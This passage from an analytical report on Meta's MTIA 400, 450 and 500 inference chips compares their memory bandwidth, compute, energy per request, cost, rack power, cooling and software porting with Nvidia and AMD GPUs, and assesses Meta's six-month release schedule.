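| HBM capacity (GB) | 288 | 288 | 384–512 | 288 | 288 | 432 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 9.2 | 18.4 | 27.6 | 8 | 19.2 | 23.3 |
| Four-bit, dense (PFLOPS) | 12 | 21 | 30 | 15 | 35 | 40.3 |
| Eight-bit, dense (PFLOPS) | 6 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 17.5 | 20.1 |
| Power (W) | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,700 | 1,400 | 1,800–2,300 (unofficial) | Not published |
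| Scale-up domain (chips) | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Scale-up bandwidth, one-way (TB/s) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Blackwell Ultra is the GPU in the GB300, and Nvidia confirms the figures for its memory and dense four-bit performance. The MI455X belongs to AMD's MI400 series, and AMD gives its launch date as 23 July 2026. The power figure for Rubin comes from AgentWiki, a weak source, but Nvidia's data centre plans support it. Nvidia puts 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW site, which works out to 2,500 W per GPU for everything, including CPUs and networking.

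MTIA 400 is a close match for Blackwell Ultra. It has 15% more memory bandwidth, 20% more eight-bit compute and 20% less four-bit compute, and its TDP is 14% lower. XPU.pub's statement that MTIA 400's four-bit peak exceeds Blackwell's is true only of the original Blackwell, which reaches 10 PFLOPS dense.

### The claim of "much higher" bandwidth

In March 2026, Meta described MTIA 450's memory bandwidth as "much higher than that of existing leading commercial products". This was correct, since MTIA 450's 18.4 TB/s was 2.3 times the 8 TB/s of the fastest GPUs then on sale from Nvidia and AMD. Google's Ironwood chip had 7.37 TB/s and Amazon's Trainium3 had 4.9 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware.

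But Meta was comparing MTIA 450, due in 2027, with products it could already buy. Two months earlier, Nvidia had announced Rubin, with 22 TB/s of bandwidth, for the second half of 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported. Nvidia has since lowered the figure to 19.2 TB/s, and Rubin is in full production. AMD expects large deployments of the MI455X in the second half of 2026. When Meta deploys MTIA 450, the chip will therefore have 4% less bandwidth than Rubin and 21% less than the MI455X.

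MTIA 500 would regain the bandwidth lead, with 44% more than Rubin and 18% more than the MI455X. According to 杨, it should reach data centres at the end of 2027. TweakTown's *AMD's confirms Instinct MI400 series AI GPUs drop in 2026* reports that AMD plans its next series, the MI500, for the same year. MTIA 500's lead may therefore also be short.

MTIA 500's memory bandwidth of 27.6 TB/s could still change. Rubin's bandwidth fell 13% between announcement and production, while that of AMD's MI400 series rose from 19.6 to 23.3 TB/s. Each of Rubin's eight HBM4 stacks delivers 2.4 TB/s, down from the 2.75 TB/s that Nvidia first announced. If MTIA 500 also has eight stacks, each must deliver 3.45 TB/s.

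### Less compute for each byte of bandwidth

MTIA 450 and Rubin have almost the same memory system, but Rubin has 2.5 times the eight-bit compute. At peak, MTIA 450 performs 380 eight-bit operations for each byte it reads, compared with about 910 for Rubin and about 860 for the MI455X. MTIA 450's ratio is lower because Meta designed it for decode.

The table shows what Meta gives up compared with GPUs on the request from the previous section, which has an 8,192-token prompt and a 500-token answer from a model shaped like Llama 3 70B. It applies the same ideal assumptions to the GPUs, including four-bit weights and full memory.

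| Chip time per request | Prefill in eight bits | Prefill in four bits |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | 0.42 s | 0.27 s |
| MTIA 400 | 0.36 s | 0.26 s |
| MTIA 450 | 0.25 s | 0.14 s |
| MTIA 500 | 0.17 s | 0.09 s |
| Rubin | 0.15 s | 0.11 s |
| MI455X | 0.12 s | 0.09 s |

Rubin could handle 1.7 times as many of these requests as MTIA 450 with eight-bit prefill, but only 1.2 times as many with four-bit prefill. Meta's chips do best when answers are long, or when four-bit arithmetic is accurate enough for the whole model.

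The gap narrows again if electricity is the limit. At full TDP, MTIA 450 uses about 350 joules per request with eight-bit prefill and 190 with four-bit. Rubin uses 260 to 340 joules with eight-bit and 200 to 260 with four-bit, if its unofficial power range is right. Blackwell Ultra, the GPU on sale when Meta announced MTIA 450, is clearly less efficient, at about 590 and 380 joules.

TDP is a rough basis for such comparisons because operators can set a lower power limit. Zhang and colleagues report that Meta runs its B200s at 750 W so that air can cool them, while the usual limit in Nvidia's eight-GPU servers is 1,000 W.

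### Utilization and software

Software heavily affects how much of its peak performance a chip reaches. Patel and Singh cite independent tests in which AMD's MI300X reached about 620 TFLOPS in BF16, less than half of its advertised 1,307. It was slower than Nvidia's H100 despite its higher peak, and they blame AMD's immature software libraries.

Zhang and colleagues ran into the same problem at Meta, where years of tuning for Nvidia GPUs had left assumptions about Nvidia's hardware in the code. For example, Nvidia's hardware runs threads in groups of 32 and AMD's in groups of 64, so a program written for groups of 32 can run poorly on an AMD chip. Tuning the models and software raised training throughput by up to 1.5 times over a direct port. After this work, the MI350X averaged 101% of the B200's throughput on Meta's production models, in line with the chips' nearly equal specifications.

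A factor of 1.5 is larger than many of the gaps between chips in the specification table. MTIA differs from Nvidia's design even more than AMD's GPUs do, so it probably needs at least as much tuning as they do. Meta says developers can move models to MTIA without rewriting them, but those models may not run fast.

Meta has the advantage of writing MTIA's compilers itself, and its engineers can change the models to suit the chip. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) describes adapting Triton, a programming language also used on GPUs, to MTIA 200, so that engineers can write code for the chip in a familiar language. AI agents also do a growing share of the tuning. Meta (2026) reports that its KernelEvolve system tests hundreds of versions of a kernel, a small program that runs one operation on the chip, and produces faster ones than human experts write. Meta uses KernelEvolve for Nvidia, AMD and MTIA chips,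 which makes Nvidia's long head start in software less valuable.

Comparing attention speeds would also require knowing how many exponentials MTIA 450 can compute per second, which Meta has not published. Blackwell Ultra computes 10.7 trillion per second, according to Wccftech.

### No public benchmark results

Independent benchmarks would settle much of this, but MTIA chips appear to have no results in MLPerf or InferenceX, two widely used public benchmarks. MLPerf's training suite includes a suitable test for MTIA 300, a recommendation model based on a design that Meta's researchers published. Nvidia reports that 64 of its GB300 GPUs finished this test in 0.67 minutes in the June 2026 round.

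The InferenceX benchmark would suit MTIA 450 and 500 better. AMD's *Win on TCO* (2026) uses it to compare the MI355X, a liquid-cooled relative of the MI350X, with the B200 on cost per token at a given response speed, running the language model DeepSeek-R1. AMD finds its GPU competitive, and cheaper at some speeds. Such a test would show directly whether MTIA saves money, but Meta has little commercial reason to enter one because it does not sell the chips.

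### The cost argument

Meta can save money with a slower chip if that chip is cheap enough. The price of a GPU includes Nvidia's or AMD's profit and a share of their development costs. With MTIA, Meta pays for manufacturing, memory and Broadcom's work, and does much of the engineering itself.

Suppose that GPUs make up half the cost of running a cluster, and that an MTIA chip costs half as much as a GPU. If all other costs per chip stay the same, the MTIA cluster costs 75% as much, so Meta saves money if each MTIA chip does more than 75% of a GPU's work. In the example above, MTIA 450 handles 81% as many requests as Rubin with four-bit prefill and 59% with eight-bit, so it would be cheaper only with four-bit prefill. If all the other costs fell in proportion to MTIA's lower power, the threshold would drop to around 60%.

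Meta also knows what its chips will run, so it can leave out features it does not need. Nvidia sells Rubin to many kinds of customer, so the GPU includes 33 TFLOPS of 64-bit arithmetic for scientific computing, which is of no use for running a chatbot. Having its own chip also gives Meta an alternative when it negotiates with suppliers. Zhang and colleagues give lower costs and less dependence on one vendor as reasons for Meta's mixed fleet.

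MTIA 200's 44% cost saving shows that the approach can work for recommendation inference. Only forecasts are available for the new chips. According to 信報財經新聞's *Meta:明年上半年將部署AI晶片Arke*, Song expects them to perform better per watt and per dollar than Nvidia's processors. *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027* (Duprey, 2026) cites a bank's estimate of the total saving. If Meta deployed 500,000 chips, $8.5 billion would be a saving of $17,000 per chip. That is conceivable for accelerators this expensive, but it depends on GPU prices and how much work each chip does.

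Development costs could reduce the saving considerably. For example, a hypothetical design cost of $1 billion per generation would add $2,000 to the cost of each chip if Meta deployed 500,000, but $20,000 if it deployed 50,000. Meta therefore has to deploy every generation in large numbers, and frequent releases make this harder.

### Earlier setbacks and continued GPU purchases

Sceptics point out that Meta decided not to use MTIA 100 widely and later cancelled Olympus, its planned training chip. XPU.pub writes that MTIA's limited deployment had so far made it look like "a vanity project", but that Meta would join the leading accelerator suppliers if it carried out its new plan.

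Meta also continues to buy GPUs on a very large scale. Techzine reports that in February 2026 it agreed to a deal for six gigawatts of AMD GPUs. 杨 puts Meta's commitment to its own chips at just over one gigawatt for the 12 months from September 2026, although the AMD deal is long-term. *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026) describes MTIA as working alongside millions of purchased Nvidia GPUs.

In October 2026, Nvidia announced that it would expand its work with Meta to speed up inference and training for Meta's Muse models. Meta will receive Vera Rubin systems, according to *Nvidia’s new Vera Rubin chips are heading to Meta* (Udinmwen, 2026). The $3 billion in that report is Nvidia's planned investment in Meta shares, not the price of the chips.

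Meta's need for training chips explains only some of these purchases. Zhang and colleagues say that Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs, mainly for inference, the work it designed MTIA 450 and 500 to do. Timing is a simpler explanation than doubts about MTIA, since Meta needs inference capacity now and cannot deploy MTIA 450 until 2027. If Meta kept buying as many GPUs for inference after its own chips were available in volume, that would be a worse sign for the programme.

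## Shared racks, six-month releases and deployment

Meta says it can release a new MTIA chip roughly every six months, while most chip companies take a year or more between releases. To do this, it works on several generations at once and reuses chiplets, racks and software. MTIA 300 is so far the only one of the four that Meta has confirmed is in production. Meta's published schedule for the other three runs to the end of 2027.

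### Overlapping designs

Yee Jiun Song told The Spokesman-Review that his team typically needs two years to take a chip from design to production. With a release every six months, Meta therefore has about four designs in progress at any time. For example, a two-year schedule for MTIA 500, due at the end of 2027, would have started around the end of 2025, before Meta had received any MTIA 450 chips.

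Meta set the fast pace because AI models can change substantially during the two years it takes to develop a chip. Overlapping designs shorten the wait for the next design to begin, though each chip still takes just as long to develop. Suppose a new technique needs hardware that engineers must include from the start of a design. If Meta started a design every two years, the technique would wait one year on average and reach production after three. With a start every six months, the average wait falls to three months and the total to 27 months. A smaller change that affects only one chiplet could go into a design already under way.

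Designers still have to predict what models will need in two years. 杨 reports that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds the company's models, helps by telling them what it expects future models to require.

Overlapping development schedules also leave little time to learn from the previous chip. The first MTIA 450s arrived on 1 September 2026, and Meta expected to finish the MTIA 500 design in about mid-October, so engineers had around six weeks to find faults in the MTIA 450 and keep them out of the MTIA 500. Mistakes are expensive because taking a chip from design to manufacture can cost billions of dollars, according to The Spokesman-Review.

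### Reused chiplets and racks

MTIA 400, 450 and 500 have the same network bandwidth inside and between racks. Meta could therefore keep the network and SoC chiplets and redesign only the compute chiplets, though it has not said which parts it carried over unchanged. The compute chiplets contain most of the circuits that Meta improved, so each generation still requires a lot of new design work.

The three chips also use the same chassis, rack and network equipment. Introducing a new rack means testing its power supply, cooling and cabling, and training technicians to repair it. Meta has found this slow with GPUs. *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* (Paul, Cherney and Nellis, 2026) quotes an internal memo as saying that adopting the latest GPUs "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time". With a shared rack, Meta does most of the testing and training once for three generations.

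A fixed rack also limits what the chip designers can change, which may be one reason network bandwidth does not rise after MTIA 400.

### Power for 72 chips

The rack has to supply 42% more power and remove 42% more heat with MTIA 500 than with MTIA 400. The table lists the TDP of the accelerators alone and the flow of water or air needed to remove their heat if the coolant warms by 10 °C.

| | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
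|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1.2 kW | 1.4 kW | 1.7 kW |
| A tray of four chips | 4.8 kW | 5.6 kW | 6.8 kW |
| All 72 chips | 86 kW | 101 kW | 122 kW |
| Water needed | 2.1 litres/s | 2.4 litres/s | 2.9 litres/s |
| Air needed | 7.2 m³/s | 8.4 m³/s | 10.1 m³/s |

Host CPUs, switches, fans and power-supply losses add to the accelerators' power draw. If they increased it by a fifth, the complete MTIA 500 system would need about 147 kW.

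Meta can build the rack for MTIA 500 from the start, but MTIA 400 would then use only 71% of the power available for accelerators. Alternatively, it can keep the frame and install stronger power supplies and pumps for the later chips.

Electrical current is a further difficulty. Meta's GB200 racks follow Open Rack V3, an Open Compute Project standard that distributes power at about 48 volts. If the MTIA racks do the same, each rack's accelerators would draw 1,800 amperes with MTIA 400 and 2,550 with MTIA 500. The heat in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so the same copper bars would give off twice as much heat.

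A new generation of chips can fit into the same rack, but a building may not be able to power as many racks. Ten megawatts would power the accelerators in 115 racks of MTIA 400 but only 81 racks of MTIA 500. The 81 racks would still have about 2.1 times as much total memory bandwidth as the 115.

### Air-assisted liquid cooling

Water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature, but many older data centres have only air conditioning and no pipes that could bring water to the racks. Meta's solution is air-assisted liquid cooling, which keeps the liquid in a closed loop beside the computers:

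1. A pump sends coolant through cold plates, hollow metal blocks pressed against the chips, where it absorbs their heat.
2. The warm coolant flows to a heat exchanger in a neighbouring rack, which works like a car's radiator.
3. Fans blow air from the room through the heat exchanger, and the cooled liquid returns to the chips.
4. The building's air conditioning removes the heat from the room.

MTIA 400 can also use facility liquid cooling, in which the building's water loop removes heat from the coolant. This avoids the need for fans and large airflow, but the required plumbing can take a long time to add to an existing building. Meta says the air-assisted version allows rapid deployment in older data centres.

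Meta's Prometheus supercluster in Ohio occupies a site that ran ordinary web traffic two years ago. According to Lee and colleagues, the cluster combines traditional buildings, buildings for AI and quickly erected structures. Prometheus uses Nvidia GPUs, but MTIA racks have to fit into the same mixture of buildings.

The heat exchangers take up extra floor space. The MTIA 400 system and its cooling equipment together are about the size of several server racks, according to LexisNexis' *Meta unveils plans for batch of in-house AI chips* (2026).

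Air-assisted cooling also does not increase the amount of heat the building can remove. In a hall designed for 10 kW per rack, the accelerators in one MTIA 500 rack would use the cooling capacity of twelve ordinary racks. The method therefore suits a modest number of racks in an older hall, but facility liquid cooling is likely to be more practical for thousands of MTIA 500 racks.

### Moving models from one chip to the next

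Meta also tries to reuse software between generations, because a new chip is of little use until models run on it. Its engineers write models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that originated at Meta and is now the most widely used of its kind. A PyTorch model specifies the calculations to perform and leaves most hardware details to the compilers.

For example, to run a PyTorch model on MTIA:

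1. A tool called torch.compile or torch.export records the model's operations as a graph, which shows how each result feeds into the next.
2. MTIA's graph compiler, which builds on PyTorch's TorchInductor, fuses neighbouring operations into larger jobs. This avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back.
3. The compiler generates kernels in Triton, and a second compiler turns them into instructions for the processing elements.
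4. An automatic tuner tries several ways of compiling the work and keeps the fastest.

Only the later steps depend heavily on the chip. When Meta moves a model from MTIA 300's single grid of 72 processing elements to MTIA 400's two grids of 48, the compilers can choose different tiles and divide the work differently, while the engineers keep the same PyTorch model. This is how Meta runs production models on GPUs and MTIA chips at the same time.

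PyTorch also has an eager mode, which runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it. This makes errors easier to find, but the compiler cannot fuse operations the program has not reached yet. MTIA supports both modes.

For language models, Meta uses a vLLM plugin that replaces important operations, such as FlashAttention, with versions written for MTIA. The rest of vLLM works as it does on a GPU, including continuous batching, in which the server adds new requests to a batch as soon as others finish.

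MTIA 450 provides some evidence that models move easily to new chips. 杨 reports that engineers had Meta's own models running on the first day of testing. But getting a model to run fast is much harder than getting it to run. One recommendation model needed eight months of tuning on MTIA 200. If every new chip required that much, the next chip would arrive before the engineers had finished.

Meta is using AI to shorten this work, with two systems that write kernels automatically, KernelEvolve and TritorX. This could matter more for MTIA than for GPUs because no outside community of programmers writes and tunes kernels for Meta's chips. Meta has not published how much time either system saves on a new MTIA generation, so it is hard to tell whether they make a six-month cycle manageable.

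### Iris, Arke and Astrid

Meta uses internal code names for the chips. Gestión's *Meta alista su propio chip de IA, así será “Astrid”* (2026) identifies MTIA 450 as Arke and MTIA 500 as Astrid. It calls Arke the third generation, counting from MTIA 300 and leaving out MTIA 100 and 200.

A third name, Iris, appeared in July 2026 in the memo that Paul and colleagues obtained. Meta had tested Iris for only six weeks, found no major problems and planned to start manufacturing it in September. The journalists describe Iris as one of the four chips announced in March but do not say which one.

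Iris is almost certainly MTIA 400. MTIA 300 was already in production in March, so it cannot be the chip Meta planned to start making in September. The first MTIA 450s arrived too late for tests Meta had completed by July, and MTIA 500 was still being designed. The timing also fits MTIA 400, since Meta had finished its laboratory tests of that chip by March.

No public source appears to confirm that production of Iris began on time. Even if it did, the chips would take months to reach data centres in large numbers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, has to process the wafers, and the finished chiplets then need to be tested and packaged with their HBM. Large deployments of MTIA 400 before the end of 2026 would therefore require production to start quickly.

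One earlier report conflicts with this account of the names. Sohail's *Meta has tasked MediaTek to develop 2nm chip for AI inference* cites the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes and links the name Arke to a chip that Meta was developing with MediaTek, a rival of Broadcom. It puts mass production in the first half of 2027, which matches MTIA 450. But the September reports on Arke by 杨 and Abdullahi both name Broadcom as Meta's design partner, and Meta says it develops the whole MTIA family with Broadcom. DigiTimes may have had the wrong partner, or Meta may have considered MediaTek and then chosen Broadcom.

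### The Broadcom agreement

In April 2026, Meta and Broadcom announced an agreement to develop several generations of MTIA chips through 2029, with an initial commitment of more than one gigawatt. Song's September figure of one gigawatt for the next 12 months probably refers to the same commitment. He expected the expansion to speed up afterwards unless the AI market or demand collapsed.

If host CPUs, networking and cooling add 40% to the accelerators' TDP, one gigawatt can power about 510,000 MTIA 450s in 7,100 racks. 300,000 of the much smaller MTIA 200s have a combined TDP of 26 MW.

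A lack of memory could also delay deployment, even if the chips are ready. The 510,000 MTIA 450s would contain about 147 million gigabytes of HBM. Paul and colleagues report a memory shortage and a long-term supply agreement between Meta and Samsung, though they do not say whether the agreement includes HBM.

One gigawatt is still a small part of Meta's plans. According to the July memo, the company aimed to deploy seven gigawatts of computing infrastructure in 2026 and double that in 2027. Even if 14 gigawatts is Meta's total capacity that year, one gigawatt of MTIA would be only about 7% of it.

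Meta may also struggle to prepare enough data-centre space and power. It added one gigawatt of capacity in the first half of 2026 and expected to add another 5.5 by the end of the year, according to Pakistan Today's *Meta to begin production of in house AI chip in September* (2026). It would therefore have to add more than five times as much in the second half as in the first. If buildings are late, Meta will have to delay installing both MTIA chips and GPUs.

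### The six-month pace so far

| Chip | Status or plan in March 2026 | Latest public information |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | In production | In production |
| MTIA 400 (probably Iris) | Laboratory tests finished | Manufacture planned from September 2026 |
| MTIA 450 (Arke) | Mass deployment in early 2027 | First samples on 1 September 2026, deployment in the first half of 2027 |
| MTIA 500 (Astrid) | Mass deployment in 2027 | Design due for completion in about mid-October 2026, deployment by the end of 2027 |

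If MTIA 400 reaches data centres around the end of 2026, two more generations would follow in 12 months, which is consistent with a release every six months. Counting from the planned start of MTIA 400's manufacture gives a slower pace of two generations in 15 months, but that count runs from the start of manufacture to deployment, not from one deployment to another.

Either way, Meta would be releasing chips much faster than before. It introduced MTIA 100 in May 2023 and MTIA 200 in April 2024, but did not describe MTIA 300 until March 2026. That history is a reason to be cautious about the new schedule, since its most demanding dates are still ahead.

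The latest dates are also slightly less ambitious than those given in March. The target for MTIA 450 has changed from "early 2027" to the first half of 2027, and the target for MTIA 500 has changed from "2027" to the end of 2027. Neither change necessarily means a delay, but both leave Meta with less time to spare.

MTIA 450 has to go from testing to manufacture faster than MTIA 400 did. About six months passed between the end of MTIA 400's laboratory tests and the planned start of its manufacture. MTIA 450 still needed months of debugging in September, so the same gap would delay the start of its manufacture until the spring or summer of 2027. Meta seems to be avoiding this delay by overlapping the two stages, since, according to 杨, TSMC was already increasing output while the tests continued. However, a serious fault discovered late could make some of those chips unusable.

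MTIA 500 has even less room for delay, because a slip of a few months would push its deployment into 2028, after AMD's planned launch of the MI500 series.
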